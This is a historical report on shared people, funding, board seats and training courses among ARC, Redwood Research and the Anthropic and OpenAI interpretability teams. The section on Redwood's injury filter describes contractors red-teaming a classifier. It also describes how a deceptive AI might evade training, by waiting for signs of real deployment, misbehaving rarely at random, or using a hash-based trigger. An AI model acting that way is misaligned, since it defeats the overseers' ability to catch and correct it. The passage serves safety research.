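# People, money and ideas shared by the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research and interpretability teams

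## The groups, their people, and what would show that an idea travelled

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. One difficulty is that engineers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good, but nobody knows what procedure the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability, one strand of alignment research, tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Since 2021, four groups in and around San Francisco have done much of this work, or of the theory meant to make it more rigorous: the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research, and the interpretability teams at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

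The groups are small and their histories overlap. People moved between them, sat on each other's boards, drew on some of the same funders and in some cases ate lunch in the same building. When two of the groups hold the same idea, sometimes one got it from the other. But people who found, fund or join neighbouring organisations tend to think alike before they ever work together, so a shared idea doesn't by itself show that one group influenced the other.

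### Who left where, and when

- 2017: Paul Christiano finishes a PhD in learning theory and joins OpenAI, where he comes to run the language model alignment team.
- 2018: Chris Olah moves from Google Brain to OpenAI, where he leads a separate interpretability group, the Clarity team.
- Around the end of 2020: Olah leaves OpenAI, as do Dario Amodei and several colleagues. In 2021 they found Anthropic.
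- January 2021: Christiano leaves OpenAI. On 26 April he publishes *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*.
- 2021: Redwood Research takes off, though *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, traces its beginnings to 2019.
- 2024: Christiano goes to the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation).
- 2026: Christiano returns to ARC as executive director, with Jacob Hilton, who had been running it, as vice-president of research. In September he also joins the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

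Christiano and Olah were colleagues at OpenAI, but they ran separate teams, not one joint programme that later split. This separation matters for everything after 2021. When the news of Amodei's departure broke, a commenter in the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered separately whether "Paul's team" and "Chris Olah's team" would follow.

Christiano explained his own exit in *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*, a public question session held a few days after the ARC announcement. He wrote that the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence". He had long expected to go back to conceptual work, and he had less to gain by staying because many of the people he talked with had left. The departures had also shaken up the organisation, which made it feel like a good moment to change his team's management, though he allowed that this might be a rationalisation. An outsider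 with only the dates would see several people leave one company within months and could not tell how much each of these reasons counted.

### The four groups

The theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does mathematical research on alignment. ARC says its researchers are dissatisfied with an algorithm if they can think of any plausible story in which it eventually breaks down, so they can discard most proposals without building them. They accept that they may miss approaches that would work because of some helpful structure in real models. The team became known for its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where humans cannot check. It has since turned to formal explanations of how networks behave. ARC's evaluations team became a separate organisation, METR. ARC's staff page lists only five full-time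 researchers, including Christiano and Hilton.

Redwood Research, in Berkeley, began as ARC's applied counterpart. *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Shlegeris, 2021) introduced a staff of ten, led by Nate Thomas, Bill Zito and Buck Shlegeris. In a reply collected under the heading *How do we know the AMA answers are coming from real Redwood staff*, Redwood said it had no active plans to do much theory of its own but would collaborate with theory researchers elsewhere. It most often asked Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, for advice. Redwood also created and ran Constellation, a shared office where ARC staff often worked, according to Redwood's hiring notice. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting physicist's account, describes ARC as still based at Constellation, alongside Redwood and well over a dozen other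 safety organisations.

Anthropic's interpretability team formed around Olah, one of the company's founders. It publishes on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which opened in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *A Mathematical Framework* sets out a way to analyze small language models mathematically. The team published a study of "induction heads" in March 2022, and in June it described a change to the design of a network's neurons that made more of them correspond to concepts a person can name. Anthropic describes this early period as mapping internal mechanisms. The team now works more on applying its methods to the company's working models, for instance by training Claude to turn its own internal numbers into readable text.

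OpenAI has had several interpretability teams in succession. The first was Olah's Clarity team, and Hilton worked on interpretability with its members before moving to ARC. After Olah left, other people took up the subject, and in 2024 OpenAI researchers decomposed GPT-4's internal states into 16 million separate patterns. The present team, led by Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist, trains small models that are easier to understand from the start. "OpenAI's interpretability team" therefore refers to different people in 2020 and 2025, so a friendship with someone on one team isn't evidence of contact with the other.

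### Layers, heads, activations and ablation

Nearly all of these networks are transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back in, so each token's list accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

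A typical layer has attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP. The attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier token, then copies over a mix of the information stored there in those proportions. The neurons work on each position separately. The strengths of all the connections in these parts are the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers the model computes when it runs on a particular text, and they change with every input.

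A circuit is a subset of these components, with their connections, that researchers say performs one identifiable task. The induction head is the best-known example. If a text contains the name "Ada Quill" and, some paragraphs later, "Ada" again, a model can predict "Quill" even if the name wasn't in its training data. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do this. The earlier head stores, at the position of "Quill", that the preceding token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the later head gives most of its weight to the position with that information and copies the token there. The same process completes any repeated pair of tokens.

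The usual way to check such a story is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and seeing what happens to the output. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a clear example. The researchers trained a model in which almost all weights were zero, then looked for the part that closes a string of Python code with the right quotation mark, single or double. In the circuit they found, two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and register its type, and one later attention operation copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task.

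The result of an ablation can depend on which kind is used. A researcher can set an activation to zero, but the network may never produce zero there in ordinary use, so any damage may come from giving later layers an unusual input rather than from losing information. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts is less disruptive. Resampling ablation replaces it with the activation the same model has on some other text. In the quotation mark example, a researcher would run the model on a string opened with a single quote and paste in the attention output from a string opened with a double quote. If the model then closes with a double quote, that output carried the quote type. If it still closes with a single quote, either the output didn't carry the type or another component carries it too. Causal scrubbing, Redwood's 2022 method for scoring explanations of a network, relies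 on this kind of replacement.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's theorists approached explanation through mathematics. By "heuristic argument" they mean a deductive estimate that treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and that later arguments can overturn. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces the idea with the question of how many twin primes (pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13) there are below a given number N.

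The chance that a number near N is prime is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, that is roughly one in fourteen. Working out exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard. But with no information about how the two events are related, the natural default is to treat them as independent and multiply their chances. That gives 1/(ln N)² for each x and about N/(ln N)² pairs, or some 5,200 pairs below a million.

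Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. This correction doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. But x is a multiple of 3 when its remainder is 0, and x + 2 is a multiple of 3 when the remainder of x is 1, so the actual chance is 1/3. The estimate is therefore multiplied by the ratio of 1/3 to 4/9, which is 3/4. The same reasoning gives factors of 15/16 for the prime 5 and 35/36 for 7, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. Together, all the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%, to about 6,900.

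The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because primes are denser among smaller numbers, but the formula used the lower density near one million for the whole range. Adding up the corrected chances number by number gives about 8,250, which is within 1% of the true count.

Such an estimate can be wrong because of luck or because the reasoner has overlooked a connection. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the method predicts about one twin pair, and finding none or three would not be surprising. Christiano and colleagues illustrate an overlooked connection with pairs of consecutive numbers, x and x + 1. Presuming only independence again predicts N/(ln N)² prime pairs up to N, which means thousands below a million. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The method's probabilities account for bad luck but not for unnoticed structure, so they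 gave no sign of this error. Proofs are so much harder to find than good estimates because a proof has to rule out every possible hidden connection.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to make this way of reasoning exact. They proposed a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, which it revises as people supply more arguments. They listed six properties that a sensible estimator should have, but knew of no estimator that had all six.

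*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* explains why someone might want this for neural networks. Testing a model on many inputs might show that it does something catastrophic less than once in a million tries. That is not nearly good enough for a system that billions of people will use for years, and no one can run enough tests to establish a figure like one in 10³⁰. An explanation might establish it. If a catastrophe needs three separate conditions inside the model, each with a chance below one in 10¹⁰, and the conditions are independent, then the chance of all three is below one in 10³⁰. But if one hidden cause could set off all three conditions at once, the real risk could be as high as one in 10¹⁰, and the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 10²⁰.

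### Influence or like minds

When two of these groups publish similar ideas, a historian can misjudge whether and how the events are connected. In this report, transfer means that a group takes up a specific idea because of contact with another group. Selection means that people who already think alike are hired, funded or housed together, so they agree without having influenced one another.

Sociologists have argued over this distinction for decades, and the best-known result is discouraging. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with a parent's question: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared taste for thrills, or because the bridge they are both standing on is collapsing. The second explanation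 is an example of homophily, the tendency to form ties with people like oneself.

Their central argument supposes that each person has some unobserved disposition, such as a taste for certain problems, that affects both whom they befriend and what they come to believe. If Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's belief last year is evidence about Joey's taste, and therefore about Ian's, which affects what Ian believes this year. So Joey's earlier belief predicts Ian's later one even if they never discussed it. Taking Ian's own earlier beliefs into account does not fix the problem, because the hidden taste can continue to affect what Ian believes.

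Comparing the two directions of a friendship can suggest influence where there is none. Some researchers had hoped this comparison would identify real influence, which should show up more strongly one way than the other if Ian names Joey as a friend and Joey does not name Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Over 5,000 runs, the standard analysis still found a difference between the two directions, with the same sign in about 77% of runs. In a second simulation, people copied their neighbours at random, and friends tended to share a trait that had no bearing on their choices. After a while the trait predicted the choices anyway. A historian can therefore mistake selection for transfer, and can just as easily conclude that people who copied one another had agreed all along.

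*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats the collapsing bridge as a separate source of error, because people with ties to each other also tend to share surroundings. Research groups that work on the same kind of model, read the same papers and worry about the same new release can converge independently. Redwood created Constellation to foster knowledge-sharing, and it probably did, but the people who work there also share surroundings, which makes it difficult to use as evidence that ideas travelled between them.

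One remedy that Shalizi and Thomas discuss is to find a third party who resembles the subject as closely as the suspected influencer does but could not have influenced him. Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis did this by comparing the effect of a wife's death on a man's health with the effect of an ex-wife's. Four research groups and a handful of ties are far too few for statistics, but they can be studied in detail, and Shalizi and Thomas grant that enough knowledge of a particular case can show influence where regressions can't.

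### Five checks

The most direct evidence that an idea travelled is explicit credit for both the person and the idea in a citation, an acknowledgement or a participant's own account. Vague thanks show little more than contact. Redwood's statement that it often sought advice from Christiano is similarly weak evidence, because it doesn't include any specific idea that came from him. Missing credit is only weak evidence that an idea didn't travel, because people rarely cite informal conversations.

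Timing can rule out transfer more easily than it can prove it. The supposed source must have had the idea first, and contact must have come before the other group took it up. Publication dates are a rough guide at best. When OpenAI announced its 16 million patterns in GPT-4, Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a running log of AI news, noted that Anthropic had announced a similar result for one of its own models a few weeks earlier. A project of that size takes longer than a few weeks, so both teams must have been at work well before either announcement.

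A shared idea is stronger evidence that one group influenced another when the idea is distinctive. Christiano and colleagues say that the presumption of independence is not new and that the mathematician Terence Tao had already set it out in nearly the same form, so a group that multiplies two probabilities together hasn't necessarily borrowed from ARC. A program that accepts defeasible arguments and obeys a particular list of properties would be better evidence of borrowing. Similarly, using ablation doesn't show who taught whom, but using an unusual rule for choosing the replacement activations might.

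Another test is whether a group without the tie reached the same idea. If one did, the tie was not needed, though it may still have sped things up. Unconnected groups are hard to find in a field that puts most of its work online, and an idea can spread through a public paper without any help from a shared board member. For example, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into simpler parts, and alongside earlier OpenAI work it cites papers on them from outside the company, including one from Anthropic.

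The last check is whether a group keeps using the idea. It may try a neighbour's method for one project and then drop it, or it may build on the method and teach it to newcomers. Dropping an idea does not mean that it never arrived, but it helps show how much the idea mattered to the group. This question is still open for Redwood, because its blog now gives the most prominence to AI control, the design of safeguards that hold even if a model is working against its operators.

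Some of these checks matter more than others. If one group specifically credits another for a distinctive idea that no unconnected group had reached, that is strong evidence of transfer, even if the idea was later abandoned. Vague credit for an idea that was already widely discussed is weak evidence, however close the two groups were. Transfer and selection can also occur together. Redwood could have hired people because they already shared ARC's view of the problem, and those people could then have learned a technique from ARC that they would not have found alone.

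## Grants, board seats and Redwood's first project

Most of the publicly recorded money behind Redwood and ARC came from two funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommends grants funded largely by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses changing panels of assessors to recommend grants, which are funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

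An anonymous critique of Redwood, published online in March 2023, counted just over $21 million in grants. That total matches the grants published by Open Philanthropy and SFF. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totaling $9.42 million in 2021 and added $10.7 million in August 2022, meant to last 18 months. SFF's $1.27 million brings the total to $21.4 million.

Later grants bring the total to about $28.9 million. The table lists what the two funders gave Redwood and ARC, but excludes grants made directly to Constellation, the shared office. Some of the dates for Redwood come from Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records. The dates for Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC come from Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022).

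| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood | $9,420,000 |
| First half of 2022 | SFF | Redwood | $1,274,000 |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $265,000 |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood | $10,700,000 |
| Second half of 2022 | SFF | ARC | $2,179,000 |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $1,250,000 |
| First half of 2023 | SFF | Redwood | $1,098,000 |
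| First half of 2023 | SFF | ARC's evaluations team | $3,247,000 |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood | $5,300,000 |
| 2024 | SFF | ARC | $197,000 |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood, for work with outside researchers | $1,100,000 |

Good Ventures lists two grants for Redwood's first round, not four, totaling $8.79 million. Perhaps the other $630,000 came from another donor. The discrepancy makes little difference to the totals.

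Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about seventeen times as much as it gave ARC. SFF gave ARC more than twice as much as it gave Redwood, but without the grant to ARC's evaluations team, each group got almost exactly $2.4 million from SFF. The groups' sizes explain some of these differences, since Redwood had up to 15 researchers and an office to run, while ARC's theory team has always been small. So the size of a grant is a poor guide to how close a group's ideas were to the funder's or anyone else's.

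A third funder, the FTX Future Fund, spent money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The fund had awarded Redwood $6.6 million, which Redwood never received. ARC announced that it would return the $1.25 million it had received from the FTX Foundation because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Future Fund's judgment of Redwood was not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy's, since Nick Beckstead, who investigated Open Philanthropy's first grants to Redwood, went on to run the Future Fund.

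The same donors also helped fund Anthropic and OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. So money from Moskovitz, directly or through Open Philanthropy, reached all four groups. Most of the grants in the table were for general support, which pays salaries and leaves the choice of research to the recipient. Shared funding is therefore better evidence that a few people with similar views about AI risk decided which groups could afford to operate than that ideas spread through the donors.

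### Constellation

The critics estimated that a third of Redwood's $21 million, about $7 million, went to Constellation. The grants were for general support, with no published split, but Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, gave the same fraction in his reply to the critique.

After that, Constellation received grants of its own. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* (2023) describes a $3 million grant in June 2023 for the Berkeley office, which was still a Redwood project and was used by people from roughly 20 organisations. Open Philanthropy later gave another $3.2 million to Constellation, by then an independent research centre. The largest grant, $16.75 million in June 2024, was for research, workshops, residencies and fellowships, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation* (2024). Including the early $7 million, the office and its programmes have received about $30 million. By the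 same count, Redwood's own research has received about $22 million.

ARC's evaluations team shared the office with Redwood's staff and ARC's theorists while the team was getting started. Some staff of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, also worked there, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. The AI companies' employees have a less clear connection to the office. Constellation's profile on the jobs site Idealist lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the places where people from its programmes later found work, which shows that people moved to the companies but not that ideas moved between the teams.

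The critics say Redwood hoped to influence researchers at the large AI companies partly by getting to know them at Constellation, and that this was one reason it put less effort into publishing. If they are right, Redwood will have passed on some ideas without publishing them.

The office may also have produced agreement through social pressure. About ten people, five of them Constellation members, told the critics that they felt pressure to conform or defer to others there, for example in conversations over lunch. A commenter from ARC's evaluations team said she had never felt this, though she added that she was happy to hold her ground. The critics admitted that the reports are anonymous and vague. If the reports are accurate, some people may have taken up a neighbour's research priorities because the neighbour was important, which a historian could easily mistake for persuasion.

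### Who sat on which board

In early 2023 Redwood's board included Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had earlier joined OpenAI's board when Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in 2017, and he stayed until 2021. He went to work at Anthropic in 2025.

Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, and over time a majority of them. Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. His trusteeship came too late to explain anything that Anthropic and ARC already had in common in 2021 or 2022, and trustees don't choose research projects.

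The Redwood seat is a better test, because Christiano also gave Redwood a specific idea.

### A filter for injuries

Christiano proposed Redwood's first large project, which was to train a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) so thoroughly that it would never let through a passage in which someone gets hurt.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained the reasoning behind it to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He divided the alignment problem into two parts, a division he credited to a blog post by Christiano. The first is oversight. People want to use powerful AI for things they can't do themselves, and they may not be able to tell whether it has done them well. Filan's example was a robot chief executive at Amazon, whose employers can't be sure which of its decisions were good for long-run profit.

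Redwood worked on the second part, which would remain even if the first were solved. Suppose people can judge every action correctly, but only slowly and at great expense. They can do this during training, but not every time the system acts in the world. Since a single bad action might be irreversible, the system has to be right almost every time without anyone checking.

Redwood chose injuries in fan fiction as a small stand-in for catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A classifier then estimated whether the added sentence introduced a new injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and the model generated another, until one passed. Redwood worked only on the classifier and left the language model unchanged.

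Ziegler saw it as an advantage of the task that no computer program can determine exactly what counts as an injury. With an automatic test, the researchers could have run millions of checks, which they wouldn't expect to be able to do with a real catastrophe. A filter could let no injuries through simply by rejecting everything, so the team also asked people to compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered sentences. They found that even a very strict filter did little harm to the writing.

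To improve the classifier, Redwood used adversarial training, which means searching for a model's failures and then training the model on them. Contractors typed in a passage and a continuation, watched the classifier's score change as they reworded the text, and tried to describe an injury that the classifier would rate as safe. After a couple of rounds, the team looked for ways to use the contractors' time more efficiently. It used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to reword existing examples. Contractors then only had to check the rewrites that the classifier had rated safe, which was much faster than inventing new examples. Redwood also built a tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements.

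Ziegler and colleagues published the results in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). On ordinary fan fiction, the filter reduced the share of continuations with a new injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The first version of the classifier had already achieved this with a strict cut-off, and adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool on purpose. The average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool, and from 13 minutes to 26 with it. The original goal was to have no failures, but at 26 minutes each, one person could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

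The two measurements correspond loosely to two ways a deceptive AI might get through training. It might wait for an unmistakable sign that it was in real use, which would be like an input chosen by an adversary. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never be caught in training but would eventually do so among the far larger number of uses afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues also describe a case that is harder to detect, in which a model misbehaves only if a standard scrambling function turns its input into a number that begins with 80 zeros in binary. About one input in 10²⁴ meets this condition, so contractors would not find one by trying examples.

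Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's hopes. In September 2022 Redwood said publicly that it had fallen well short of its target and still saw failures when it sampled text at random. Redwood moved on to interpretability but later gave that up too.

### Did the board seat matter?

There is good evidence that Christiano's idea reached Redwood. The project's leader credited him with the specific argument behind the project, and the timing fits, since Christiano had written in 2018 about using adversarial training to prevent rare but disastrous failures.

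The idea was only partly distinctive. As Ziegler said, adversarial training was already a standard technique. Academic researchers mostly used it against tiny changes to an input, such as pixel changes that no one would notice. Redwood allowed any input and cared about only one kind of failure, but wanted to make that failure extremely rare. One commenter on the critique pointed to similar earlier work at Meta, where people also wrote examples to defeat language models, and guessed that perhaps a hundred papers had done something like it. A member of Redwood's project replied that he had fooled one of Meta's models by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed Redwood's own tools to fool Redwood's model. Redwood may have gone further than others, but it didn't need Christiano to learn about adversarial training. He supplied the reason for using it and the decision to set such an ambitious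 goal.

It's much less clear that Christiano's board seat had anything to do with Redwood's choice of first project. Before joining Redwood, Ziegler had worked on OpenAI's alignment team, where he and Christiano published together in 2019. Christiano was also one of the people Redwood regularly asked for advice. When Redwood launched, he described it as "unusually aligned with my sense of what is important". By his own account, then, he supported the group because it already shared his priorities. He then gave it a project that it probably would not have chosen otherwise, but he could have done that as a former colleague or an adviser, without a board seat.

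The project seems to have had less effect on Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what users send to a chatbot and what it writes back. They closely resemble Redwood's filter, and Anthropic also offered people money to get past them. But Anthropic trained them mainly on examples that language models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood has reported that when he asked Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, about the connection, Perez said Redwood's paper had little influence on Anthropic's later classifier work.

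This is one person's report of another's answer, and Perez can't know where every colleague got every idea. But it deserves some weight, because Shlegeris had good reason to hope for a different answer. Perez had also come to the subject through his own work. He was lead author on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which one model writes questions meant to make another misbehave. Filan noticed the similarity to Redwood's use of GPT-3 and asked Ziegler about it. The two groups could easily have arrived at similar filters independently.

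### Whether funder, board and grantee were too close

Critics of the board arrangement thought Open Philanthropy was too close to Redwood to judge it. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and some Open Philanthropy staff worked in Redwood's office. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood more than $9 million in Redwood's first year, when the group had almost no track record. Because Open Philanthropy already knew Redwood's plans and results from the inside, Redwood had little need to publish work that outsiders could assess.

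Redwood's critics estimated that it had 3.5 times the annual funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley that received about $3 million a year, and argued that it hadn't produced 3.5 times as much. The ratio looks too high. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to Redwood was for 18 months, so it came to about $7.1 million a year. If a third of that went to Constellation, about $4.8 million a year was left for Redwood itself, or 1.6 times what the Berkeley centre received. The critics acknowledged that the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment, and that Redwood's salaries were two to three times those of an academic lab.

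Some readers thought the complaint about the board was backwards. One argued that funders commonly take board seats, and that this is responsible when the investment is large. FTX's investors had no seats on its board, and many people blamed them for this after the collapse. This is a fair defence of oversight, but it doesn't address how a board seat might affect later grant decisions. A director can see problems that an outsider would miss, but may also come to feel responsible for the organisation's success. Both matter if the director also helps to decide on the next grant. Open Philanthropy could have kept its seat and asked someone with no connection to Redwood to review the research.

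Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, disputed the idea that Redwood had taken money from better projects. He said that Open Philanthropy had more money than it could easily spend, but not enough time to evaluate proposals. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that Redwood took up that time too. He was glad that Redwood existed, but disappointed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded some academics whom he considered obvious choices. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker answered that she hadn't rejected the people he suggested. She said she had been slow to contact them because she was busy with applicants who lost their funding when FTX collapsed. Being well known to a busy funder is an advantage, though this exchange doesn't prove favouritism.

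The critics also called the failure of the injuries project "wholly unsurprising", given nearly a decade of failed attempts to make image classifiers robust. Steinhardt objected that anyone can tell such a story about an ambitious project after it fails. He thought the mistake was attempting two hard things at once: defending against every possible input, and using a definition of failure that only people could apply. Redwood cared mainly about the first. Another commenter thought the project had been more feasible than the critics allowed, because Redwood originally wanted to eliminate only failures that the model had the knowledge to avoid. That goal would excuse a classifier for missing the injury in "His mitochondria were liberated" if it lacked the necessary knowledge of biology.

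Thomas replied for Redwood that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting the project. He agreed that Redwood's output was too low and said its worst mistake was growing too quickly. As one reader pointed out, he didn't respond to the charge about conflicts of interest. He did mention that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him several times about growing too fast, and that he had been wrong to disagree.

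Both sides could cite this. Karnofsky's closeness to Redwood evidently didn't stop him from seeing its main weakness or telling Thomas about it. But Redwood kept growing despite the warnings from a director who also helped run its largest funder.

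## The training courses MLAB and REMIX

Redwood ran two training courses in the Berkeley office it shared with ARC. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) taught people to build neural networks. REMIX, a month-long programme in the winter of 2022–23, taught a larger group to explain small language models with causal scrubbing, Redwood's own method. A course should spread ideas more easily than a grant or a board seat, because the teachers decide what everyone learns. But a course is also a way to recruit, and it tends to attract people who already agree with the teachers.

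### Three weeks of building networks

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, announced MLAB in November 2021. They planned to bring about 20 people to Berkeley from 3 to 22 January 2022, at no cost to the participants. According to Redwood Research, 28 people took part. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris recalled that the course took place in December 2021 with about 40 people. However, he was speaking from memory more than three years later, and 40 was the number of places planned for the second round, in August 2022.

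Shlegeris designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded App Academy, a coding school Shlegeris had attended at 19. Shlegeris wanted to recreate the school's intensity, with people programming for most of the day and someone always nearby to help when they got stuck. MLAB's participants wrote code in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and readings. Engineers from alignment organisations taught the course, helped by paid teaching assistants.

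In the first week, participants learned PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and wrote a simple copy of part of it, including backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect a network's error. They also rebuilt an image classifier layer by layer and loaded a trained model's weights into it. In the second week, they did the same with two language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The third week covered training across several processors and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Participants practised interpretability techniques in all three weeks.

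An optional day on eliciting latent knowledge was the only item on this list that came directly from ARC. In the final survey, participants said they were surprised that the main curriculum didn't cover more alignment. Shlegeris explained that alignment research on machine learning systems needs basically the same skills as understanding them for any other purpose. He thought the best curriculum for people who wanted to work on machine learning elsewhere would be "not that different". So MLAB passed on skills, but most of what it taught was too widely known to be evidence that an idea had moved from one group to another.

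### People who were already interested

The first announcement invited "technically talented effective altruists", members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For the second round, Redwood said it would strongly favour people who wanted to work on alignment or on the movement's other causes. Some participants were already well established, including Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at Anthropic before he took the course in the summer of 2022. He was impressed by its quality but said he would have got much more out of it a year or two earlier.

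Shlegeris told Greenblatt that about 70% of the motivation for MLAB was to help people already quite interested in safety work get jobs and do them better. He thought perhaps a majority of participants now worked on AI safety, but that many of them would have done so without the course.

Shlegeris remembered one exception, a young trader at a well-known firm who had had little contact with people in AI safety. The trader warned the organisers that he was very unlikely to change careers because he would have to give up a very high salary. When Shlegeris ran into him years later, the trader was working on safety at an AI company. MLAB may have changed his mind, although he had already been curious enough to spend three weeks on a course with alignment in its name.

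Redwood had many more applicants than places. Comparing alumni with similar applicants who were rejected would be a better way to judge the course's effect than counting successful alumni, since some of those rejected presumably ended up in the same jobs.

### REMIX and its required method

Redwood Research announced REMIX in October 2022, with places for 30 to 50 people, at least twice as many as Redwood ever had on its research team. Participants would be paid and stay for a month or more. They needed some programming and linear algebra but no experience of interpretability, and Redwood was keen to have people who had done experiments in other sciences, such as biology or economics. When an applicant asked whether participants should bring research plans, Redwood answered that its staff would direct the work by default.

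Redwood wanted explanations of many more model behaviours than its own staff could study. It had recently investigated how GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, completes a sentence in which Bob and Alice visit a shop and Alice then hands an apple to someone. The model predicts "Bob", and Redwood had identified attention heads that are mostly responsible for this prediction. It didn't know whether other models used the same mechanism, or how often parts of the mechanism were used in other tasks. Redwood also hoped to hire some of the participants, and to practise running a very large research project in case alignment ever needed one.

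The first week was a course in the style of MLAB. On Monday participants would learn Redwood's software for taking networks apart, and on Tuesday they would use it to reproduce known results about induction heads, the components that complete repeated pairs of tokens. On Wednesday they would test those results with causal scrubbing. On Thursday they would study a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced, and on Friday they would reproduce parts of the work on Bob and Alice.

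After that, small groups would investigate behaviours of their own choosing, most likely in GPT-2 small. A group would look for patterns, guess what some part of the model was doing and design a test. Often the guess would be half right, and the group would refine it and test again. Results could be puzzling even when a guess was good. When Redwood's researchers removed the influence of the heads that seemed mainly responsible for predicting "Bob", the model did almost as well as before, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate.

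Participants could explore however they liked, but they had to apply causal scrubbing to all serious results before submitting them for internal review. Redwood had previously been reluctant to spread interpretability research across many people because there was no clear standard for judging their explanations. Causal scrubbing let Redwood automatically generate tests that could show an explanation was wrong, though they could never confirm that it was right.

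REMIX is much more likely than MLAB to have passed on Redwood's ideas. Causal scrubbing was a distinctive method, and Redwood had not yet published its main causal scrubbing results when it announced REMIX. The technical write-up, *Causal scrubbing*, suggested that readers who wanted to try the method in person apply to the programme. Anyone who used it there almost certainly learned it from Redwood.

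### Doubts about the research

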